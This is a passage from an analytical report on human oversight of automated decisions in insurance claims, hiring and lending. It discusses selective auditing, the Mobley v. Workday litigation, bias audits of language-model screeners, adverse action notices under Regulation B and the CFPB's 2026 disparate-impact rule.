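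*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. An auditor checks every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of the rest, and the threshold changes with the errors she finds. Suppose the insurer wants to miss no more than 20% of errors and spot-checks 5% of the confident files. An error found in a spot check stands for about 20 errors among the confident files, so it raises the threshold sharply, and the auditor then checks many more files. An error found among the uncertain files lowers the threshold by one seventy-fifth as much. If errors are common enough, the share missed settles near 20% however poor the confidence scores are, although poor scores mean more auditing. But the proof assumes that the auditor is always right, and no reviewer in the experiments came close to that. Gibbs and colleagues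 tested the method on tasks such as screening unsafe chatbot answers and labelling images, not on decisions about people.

The reviewer also needs to know where in the file to look. In a simulation, Chohlas-Wood compared ranking SNAP cases by their risk of error with having a language model flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Flags alone brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions with error rates of at least 6% below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. Risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. Much of the combination's cost advantage comes from the assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects 80% of real errors, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can flag SNAP errors this reliably.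 It also can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

### Approvals and refusals

Requiring review only for adverse decisions would save a lot of time. If 120 of a reviewer's 400 files are refusals and she reads only those, she has four minutes for each instead of 72 seconds.

The stakes also differ, because *H* and *L* swap when a reviewer checks an approval. Correcting a wrongful approval saves the insurer $2,000, while overturning a right one costs the claimant $5,000. At the same rates as before, corrections are worth $64 per file and wrongful overrides cost $92. After the $25 review cost, checking an approval loses $53, whereas checking a refusal gains $98. Organisations also need less prompting to check approvals, because they usually pay for the wrongful ones themselves.

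Approvals can also be worth reviewing. US law requires the Social Security Administration (SSA) to review at least half of the disability claims that state agencies approve, before the approvals take effect. State officials make these decisions, not AI. According to the SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, it spent $74 million on 358,000 reviews in the 2024 fiscal year and reversed about 5,700 decisions. It expects about 3,200 of those reversals to survive appeal and to save $919 million over the applicants' lifetimes. At that rate, fewer than one review in 100 would produce a lasting change, but each change would save about $290,000 on average.

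The other 2,500 or so people win a disability benefit, lose it on review and get it back on appeal. The annual report includes $14 million for handling appeals but nothing for what these people go without while they wait. Some may have won their appeals with new evidence, so the totals don't show how many of the reversals on review were mistakes.

Anthropic's usage policy lets a customer skip human review of some approvals, but not refusals, where the law allows. The AI's recommendation must be "wholly favorable" to the person and must concern paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, or granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval or one with conditions doesn't qualify. If Claude recommended paying Laura AUD 150 of the AUD 250 she claimed for her spoiled food, someone would have to review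 the recommendation.

German law makes a similar distinction. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces in English, lets an insurer decide automatically under an insurance contract if it grants the request or if it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment. In the second case, if the insurer pays less than the full amount, it must tell the person that they can contest the decision and have a human look at it.

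Anthropic's waiver doesn't cover credit or employment, although both are on the policy's list of high-risk areas. The policy doesn't explain why, but there are good reasons. A loan can harm the person who gets it. If software misreads a borrower's monthly income as $4,800 instead of $3,800, the lender may approve repayments she can't afford, and she could lose her car and damage her credit record. She is unlikely to appeal an approval, and the lender might not object either if its fees and interest cover the defaults. The policy separately bans predatory lending, but a loan can be unaffordable without being predatory.

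Hiring is different because choosing one candidate means rejecting others. When an employer with 600 applicants invites eight to an interview, it makes eight favourable decisions and 592 adverse ones with a single ranking. If only the rejections needed review, the software would fill all eight interview places, and a reviewer who later found a better applicant among those rejected would have no place to offer her. The same applies to a flat with 30 applicants or a university course with limited places.

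By that reasoning, the waiver for healthcare services and public benefits is too broad in places. If a treatment programme has only 100 places, giving one to a patient takes it from somebody else. A benefit paid by mistake can also become a debt if the office later asks for the money back. The waiver works best for claims like Laura's, where the insurer pays in full, she can keep the money and no other claimant loses a place.

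A rule for refusals also has to cover refusals under other names. FRAC describes food stamp applicants who can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview. The state records them as properly denied for missing it, so they don't appear in the error rate for refusals. An insurer could similarly close a claim as "incomplete" or leave it pending for months.

### Rights and reviewer time

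Many people would object to any of these calculations because they think a right shouldn't depend on whether it is worth $25 to honour it. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions about individuals, contains no cost test, and it applies to significant decisions in a person's favour as well as refusals. The formula also measures harm in dollars, so a refusal of $250 counts for a twentieth as much as a refusal of $5,000, although the smaller sum may matter more to a household with no savings. An organisation can correct for this by setting *H* according to hardship, but a person whose refusal falls below the threshold still gets no review.

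The usual reply is that reviewer time is scarce under any rule. Suppose the insurer has 500 hours for its 10,000 refusals. If the law entitles everyone to a human review and the insurer hires no more reviewers, each file gets three minutes, and a reviewer who needs to find a letter on page 23 will probably miss it. Spending the same hours on 2,000 files would give each one 15 minutes. Dividing the time equally also rations it, and may leave more people wrongly refused than reviewing fewer files carefully.

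That reply is correct but incomplete, because the insurer chose to have only 500 hours and could buy more with the money that automation saves. A shortage of hours is also a better reason to leave unquestioned files unchecked than to ignore a claimant who says her refusal is wrong. In the example, 80 of the wrongly refused people appeal. If 120 correctly refused people also appeal, giving all 200 an hour each takes 200 of the 500 hours. The insurer can do that for everyone who asks, without calculating whether each appeal is worth it, and use the formula to allocate the other 300.

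## Hiring: when a ranking becomes the decision

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 50 applications and hires one person. She rejects 49 people after reading their applications. The other 950 are rejected on their ranking alone, although every rejection email carries her name. If she read the top 200 instead, the share of rejections based on ranking alone would fall from 95% to 80%. That share therefore depends partly on how many hours the employer gives its recruiters, which the vendor doesn't control and may never learn.

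A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications can't correct the ranking's mistakes among the other 950, however skilled she is. Suppose 100 of the applicants could do the job well and the ranking puts 20 of them in the top 50, four times as many as a random draw would. Even if she recognises all 20, she never sees the other 80. The employer may not mind, since with one vacancy it has to turn away 99 of the 100 anyway. Applicants have more reason to mind if the same kinds of people keep ranking below the top 50. Reading 50 applications chosen at random from the 950 would take two and a half hours at three minutes each. It would turn up about four of the 80 and give the employer a first idea of whom the ranking misses.

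A strict cut-off also enlarges the effect of small biases. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and the software rates one group lower than an equally qualified one by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). If the recruiter reads the top half of applications, the pass rates are 52% and 48%, a ratio of 0.92. If the recruiter reads only the top 5%, the same bias produces pass rates of about 5.5% and 4.5%, a ratio of 0.81, which barely satisfies the four-fifths rule.

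### Managers who overruled a test, and an AI that only interviewed

Reading further down the list improves hiring only if recruiters choose better than the software does. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined this at 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a job test at different times, so the economists could compare people hired with and without it. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Once a firm had the test, its new employees stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, ended up with employees who left sooner.

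If managers had made exceptions because they knew things the test missed, those exceptions should have produced better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Their result supports Meehl's advice to count how exceptions turn out before allowing more. However, they measured how long people stayed, which matters to a firm that has to train replacements but isn't the same as doing the job well. They also studied a purpose-built test, so an employer can't assume the result holds for a language model reading CVs.

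*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested a different division of work. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interviews and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire. About 9.7% of applicants in the AI group received an offer, compared with 8.7% in the human group, a difference of 12%. The number who started work was 18% higher in the AI group, and the number still there after 30 days was 17% higher. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

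This is good evidence for letting software gather information and leaving the choice to people. According to the transcripts, the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, and the recruiters had it when they decided. No applicant was hidden from the recruiters because of a score. The AI still influenced the results, since the same recruiters made more offers when it asked the questions. Here its influence helped applicants, but 30 days is too short to show how well the extra hires did the job.

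### Audits of language models that screen applicants

Neither study used a language model to score CVs. Audits of that practice have found biases that vary with the model and its instructions. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men. The gaps could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

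Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an employer's wording can affect whether a model discriminates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instructions not to discriminate prevented bias in simple tests. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. A vendor could therefore test its model honestly, find no bias, and sell it to an employer whose instructions make it biased.

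A language model that screens CVs can also favour those written with the same model, a bias unrelated to race or sex. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the screening model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. A recruiter reading the top 50 would see well-written CVs and have no reason to suspect this bias.

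Models can also score the same applicant differently. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) cites a 2026 audit by Zhu and colleagues of models that score job interviews. The audit found that some models repeated their own scores more consistently than others, and that the level of agreement between models varied. The choice of model therefore decides some applications, and applicants usually won't know which one the employer chose.

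The audits don't point to a single bias that a vendor could remove once for every customer, so each employer needs to test its own setup, with its own instructions and cut-off, by swapping names on real applications and comparing who reaches the top 50. The pymetrics results showed that it also has to test each job separately.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering whether the vendor must also answer for a ranking. Employers use Workday's software to receive and screen job applications. The company says it processed almost a million a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at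 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. Lin accepted his argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, so a company that takes over a traditional task of employers, such as rejecting applicants,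 can be liable in its own right, whether a person or a program does the task. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software helped make hiring decisions, unlike a spreadsheet that only filters applicants as the employer instructs.

Lin tested the argument on a hypothetical vendor whose software secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor isn't their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also discussed an earlier appeal ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under federal discrimination laws, partly because an employer that has to pay will soon correct its staff. These laws already protect the recruiter in much the way that supporters of organisational accountability want. But Lin thought the ruling's reasoning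 didn't protect Workday, because its customers allegedly lack tight control over its tools.

At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue his claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. The applicants had in common that Workday's system scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday objected that it never recommends anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an applicant's skills with the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*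 (2025) says that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. Lin left open whether a "good" or "fair" label would also count.

Provisional certification mainly allows lawyers to notify people who might join. Workday speculated that that group could include hundreds of millions. More than 15,000 had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

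### The 2026 rulings and the motions still to come

On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July because an appeal then would not bring the case closer to an end. A higher court could therefore still reject the age claim after years of work on it.

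Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 1 June a ruling that Workday can withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs because attorney-client privilege protects it. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Applicants can't check that claim against the data, so the part of accountability that involves explaining a decision remains weak even as the case moves forward.

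On 22 June Lin let the claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers are liable. The plaintiffs had also alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and that allegation established enough of a link to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere.

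In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening design across its customers, so a court can decide once whether it disadvantages a group. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the case concerns three features built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, and that recruiters and managers at each employer decided whom to reject. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

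Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to assuming that the software caused any given rejection, but it doesn't show that the features were harmless. Most applications fail with or without the features, so a tool could lower older applicants' chances from 6% to 4% and nearly all of them would report rejection either way. Measuring the difference would require interview rates by age, and Workday says the data the parties exchanged contain no ages.

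### What vendor liability would change

If the agent theory survives, rejected applicants could hold the vendor to account as well as the employer. The vendor is often the only party that could detect a disparity between groups. If 5.5% of one group and 4.5% of another reach the recruiter, an employer with 500 applicants from each group can't tell the gap from chance. Across 100 such employers, a gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but only the vendor can pool their records. Without the agent theory, an applicant in Mobley's position would have to sue employers one by one, each with too few applicants to rule out chance.

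The theory is harder to apply where a recruiter reads the recommendations. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a vendor is still an agent if recruiters are free to reject its recommendations but almost never do. Applicants could support such a claim with the vendor's advertising about how much screening time the product saves. In the example of 1,000 applicants, this test would treat the vendor as having made the entire decision on the 950 unread applications, while its responsibility for the 50 that were read would depend on how the recruiter used the ranking.

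Chang's test leaves some applicants with only the employer to sue. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download has no agreement to act for the employer that later uses it to rank CVs, so it isn't an agent. Contracts can also shift the cost between vendor and employer after a judgment. Chang sees no harm in that, and points out that recruiters and staffing agencies have worked under agency liability for decades. The applicant would be paid either way, but if the contract makes each employer reimburse the vendor, the vendor has less reason to repair the model.

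Similarly, California's employment discrimination regulations already define an agent as anyone acting for an employer to perform a function the employer traditionally performs, including through an automated decision system.

In January 2026, job applicants sued the vendor Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people the right to see reports companies compile about them and to dispute mistakes. They say Eightfold gathered information about them without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". A win would help applicants find out what the software got wrong, which a discrimination case doesn't necessarily do.

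### How a fault gets lost between vendors

Mobley's case has one defendant, but many employers combine products from several companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed the research and law on such combinations in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They argue that a CV parser, which turns each CV into structured data, may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking program and cut-off.

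Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The parser loses qualifications issued under a former surname, which drops 100 of the women from the process. A second company's program ranks everyone else. The employer then removes anyone with a career break longer than six months.

| Stage | Who controls it | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's pass rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | First vendor | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
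| Ranking | Second vendor | 200 of 1,000 | 162 of 900 | 0.90 |
| Career-break filter | Employer | 150 of 200 | 108 of 162 | 0.89 |
| Whole process | No single party | 150 of 1,000 | 108 of 1,000 | 0.72 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it. Both vendors can produce an honest audit, and the employer can say it relied on them. A woman whose diploma the parser lost would not find out which company to complain to. Fixing the parser alone would raise the final ratio only to 0.80, so neither vendor's fault explains the whole gap.

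A language model adds another company, its supplier, to the chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a system that uses an outside supplier's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that builds the recruitment system must show that it complies, but it may not get the necessary technical information from the model's supplier. The employer has even less information, and the recruiter who makes the final decision has the least.

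New York City's law on bias audits in hiring puts every duty, including the yearly audit, on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. It is also unclear whether "the tool" means the parser, the ranking program or everything together. A yearly audit may be out of date within weeks if the vendor changes its model or the employer moves the cut-off.

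The employer can count who applied and who reached an interview, as the last row of the table does, without understanding any of the software. Sharma and Molamohammadi's further claim, that nobody can see enough to audit the integrated system even if all the companies cooperate, therefore seems too pessimistic. The employer can find the gap itself and needs the vendors' help only to find the cause. This is a good reason to make the employer answer to applicants first, and to give it a contractual right to the vendors' records.

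### Dismissals in California, notice in Connecticut and inspections in Europe

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires a human to corroborate an automated system's output before an employer relies on it to discipline or dismiss a worker. Under the state's default rule for new statutes, it applies from 1 January 2027 unless its text sets a later date. Corroborating an output takes more than agreeing with it, because the reviewer needs evidence besides the output. If software flags a warehouse worker as too slow, a manager might check whether the worker's scanner was broken that week.

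SB 947's duty to have someone look for other evidence doesn't extend to hiring, so it would not help the 950 applicants. This limit makes the law easier to follow, since an employer dismisses far fewer people than it rejects and usually has records and colleagues to consult about someone who already works there. But an applicant rejected because of a faulty score may suffer as much as a worker dismissed because of one.

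Connecticut's SB 5 does cover applicants. Since 1 October 2026 it has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Colorado's statute has a similar rule. Connecticut also requires employers to give notice when they use automated tools in employment decisions, since people can't contest what they don't know about. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a Reuters report, says experts think this lack of awareness may be why so few applicants have sued over such tools. But an applicant can't learn from such a notice whether she ranked 51st or 951st, or whether anyone opened her application.

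The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. In these yearly actions, participating authorities examine the same subject in their own countries and compare their findings. They will apply the GDPR, so they don't need to wait for the AI Act's delayed duties on recruitment software. An authority could ask an employer how many of the applications it rejected had been read by a person. Few employers probably keep that figure, though it would be better evidence of human involvement than a policy promising it.

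### An interviewer that declines to decide

Software could also leave some decisions open when evidence is missing, instead of treating the gap as bad evidence. An engineer who doesn't mention testing her code has not shown that she skips it, but a scoring program may mark her down as if she had. Alsayed tested leaving such decisions open in November 2026, using 540 invented interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations.

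Alsayed's system judges each answer on three criteria. It recommends advancing the applicant if the answer contains positive evidence on all three, and rejecting her if it contains negative evidence on at least one. Otherwise it defers. It also checks that any passage it quotes as evidence appears in the answer. It then compares three versions of an answer that express the same content in different words, and defers all three unless they all lead to the same recommendation to advance or reject. This comparison might help because, in an earlier test, one program advanced an answer about duplicate customer orders in one wording and rejected it in the two others.

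The final test used 216 answers and compared four methods.

| Method | Answers decided | Disagreement with reference | Answers deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores, deferring those in the middle | 71% | 2.0% | 62 |
| Positive, negative or missing evidence | 93% | 4.5% | 16 |
| The same, with checked quotations | 90% | 4.1% | 21 |
| The same, with consistent wording as well | 85% | 3.8% | 32 |

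Deferring more cases didn't reliably remove the doubtful ones. The wording check deferred 11 more answers, ten of which had agreed with the reference. In each of the five groups they came from, two versions had led to "advance" and the third to "defer", so the check deferred all three. The simple scores had the lowest disagreement but also left the most answers undecided. Checking quotations changed little, since a genuine quotation can still be poor evidence.

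The reference judgments came mostly from AI, and the same family of models wrote the answers, so a judgment that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. Alsayed doesn't claim that the system would lead to better hires. A real applicant also gives only one answer, so an employer that wanted to use the wording check would presumably have to generate the other versions, and rewriting the answer could change its meaning.

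Alsayed points out that human oversight requires more than deferring a case. Somebody has to collect more evidence, a particular person has to be responsible for reassessing the applicant, and the applicant needs a way to challenge a doubtful judgement. At the rate in the final test, 1,000 interviews would produce about 148 deferrals, and a 20-minute follow-up with each of those applicants would take about 49 hours. An employer that set aside one afternoon would leave most of them waiting, and would in effect reject them when it filled the job with someone the software had advanced.

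## Lending: automated decisions with a duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down since the 1970s, which American employers rarely have to do. For much of that time, software has made many of the lenders' decisions. Fair Isaac launched its general-purpose FICO credit score in 1989, and a card issuer can now refuse an application without a person reviewing it. Lending is therefore a long-running test of whether an organisation can be accountable for decisions that no person made.

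The main statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, bans discrimination in credit on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. It lets a borrower sue the lender for her losses, legal fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The act doesn't require a loan officer to look at the application.

### The adverse action notice

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires a lender to tell an applicant that it has refused her credit, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, this "adverse action notice" must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation, saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

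The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, says in its official commentary that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. It sets no number, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the company that supplied it, so that the applicant can get a free copy.

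### One refusal, from score to reasons

Suppose a borrower who missed two payments because her bank froze her account by mistake applies for a car loan. The lender's scoring model awards points for five factors and requires a total of 200. She gets 155. To find the principal reasons for denying the loan, the lender compares her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, one of the methods the commentary permits.

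| Factor | Her file | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Two missed payments | 30 | 62 | 32 |
| Card balances | 71% of her limit | 28 | 45 | 17 |
| Age of oldest account | Three years | 25 | 36 | 11 |
| Recent credit applications | Four | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Income relative to the loan | High | 50 | 32 | None |

The notice lists the first four factors in that order, and every reason is true. But she can't tell from it what would have changed the result. Suppose she spends a year paying down her cards, which adds 32 points, and applies for no other credit, which adds eight. She would then have 195 points, and the lender would refuse her again unless her older accounts or the passage of time added a few more. A clean payment record alone would have added 50 points and got her the loan. The regulation doesn't require the lender to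 tell her this, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The commentary also allows lenders to compare her with the average for all applicants. If applicants average 64 points for payment record and 66 for card balances, her shortfalls become 34 and 38, and her card balances become the main reason. Two lenders with the same model and the same file could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons.

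Machine-learning models make this harder because they don't assign separate points to each factor. For example, a model might estimate a borrower's risk of default at 5% if she has neither missed payments nor high card balances, 7% with only the missed payments, 8% with only the high balances and 18% with both. She has both, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. SHAP, a common technique for explaining such models, averages the effect of each factor over the orders in which the factors could be added. It attributes six percentage points of her risk to the missed payments and seven to the balances. A notice based on those figures would list both, and she would probably conclude that she has to fix both, although fixing either would be enough.

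Some reasons are accurate but make no sense to the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if the model used it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The missed payments are a more serious problem for this borrower. She learns from the notice that they counted against her, so she knows the bank's letter matters, but ECOA gives her no right to have anyone at the lender read it. Disputing her credit report probably won't help either, since she did miss the payments.

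### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB had issued two circulars on credit decisions made by AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with lenders that tick the nearest box on the regulation's sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. "Purchasing history" would probably also be inadequate if the lender cut her credit limit because of the kind of shop she used.

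CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The circulars interpreted the law and didn't create the duty to give reasons, so that duty still applies to lenders that use AI. But lenders no longer have the agency's view of how it applies to models they can't explain. A borrower can still argue in court that a vague reason breaks the regulation, but she can't cite either circular as the regulator's current position.

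### Discrimination that nobody intended

The CFPB changed the rules on discrimination much more. On 22 April 2026 it published a final rule under which ECOA no longer covers disparate impact, the kind of claim Mobley is pursuing against Workday. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to refusal notices. A lender's use of a neutral factor now breaks the rules only if the factor is a proxy for a characteristic such as race and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

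The lender South wrongly refused 16% of reliable borrowers from group B and 4% from group A. It could send an accurate notice to each of the 64 reliable borrowers it refused in group B, and none of the notices would reveal the gap. Before July 2026, those borrowers could have argued that South had to justify the gap or use a less discriminatory model. Under the new rule, they need evidence of intent, which is hard to find when a model has selected the factors from past data.

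The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias had sued over it in May, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), the written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October.

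Other laws still cover some of these cases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans but not to credit cards or most car loans. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

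### Whether loan officers are fairer than software

The evidence on whether loan officers discriminate less than software is mixed, and it mostly doesn't favour the officers. If they did discriminate less, that would be a good reason to keep them in charge.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied interest rates on American mortgages. For many of these loans, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, bears the risk of default and charges the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, default risk doesn't justify charging one more than the other. Yet lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at 0.079 percentage points for home purchases, or about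 $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. It also found that the difference was 40% smaller at online lenders that relied on algorithms.

That 40% is still widely quoted, but the published version is less favourable to algorithms. It found similar gaps at online and traditional lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at online lenders only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Removing the loan officer didn't reliably remove the gap. A program can charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, and if those people are more often Black or Hispanic, the gap appears without a prejudiced employee. The adverse action notice doesn't help these borrowers, because under ECOA a borrower who accepts the lender's offer at a higher rate hasn't been refused.

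*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that automation made a larger difference to who got a loan at all. The study covered the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Online lenders with automated processes made about 17% of the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. Where Black owners applied probably doesn't fully explain this, because traditional banks' lending to Black-owned firms increased when they automated their own processing, and online lenders' share was especially high in places with more racial hostility. The lenders bore no risk of default, so the results are good evidence about bias and delay in handling applications, but weak evidence about how well software judges risk.

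Better forecasts can also widen the gaps between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used records of millions of US mortgages to predict default with a conventional statistical model and with machine learning. Machine learning was somewhat more accurate, and it lowered the estimated risk for roughly 65% of white and Asian borrowers but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. This difference arose mainly because the new model could fit more complicated patterns in the permitted data, and much less because it could infer race from those data. Removing race and its obvious proxies would therefore leave most of the difference. The results are simulations, because no lender in the study switched models.

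*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) provides the best evidence for giving lending staff some discretion. It reports a randomised experiment on a platform for companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Some companies got a slider that let them adjust the model's assessment of a customer, while others saw the assessment without the slider. The companies with the slider made better credit decisions. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite among hiring managers. A likely reason for the difference is that a supplier has information about a regular customer that the model lacks, such as why a payment was late. A bank employee reading a stranger's car loan application doesn't have such information unless the applicant can provide it.

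### Language models as underwriters

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the model to decide without bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

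Those models are two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. The instruction is also unreliable, since Karvonen and Marks found that similar wording stopped working once a hiring prompt included realistic details. Separately, a language model can quickly write a fluent refusal notice, but if its reasons are as unreliable as those AlMarri and colleagues tested, a lender that copied them into a notice could break Regulation B even if the refusal was correct.

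### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

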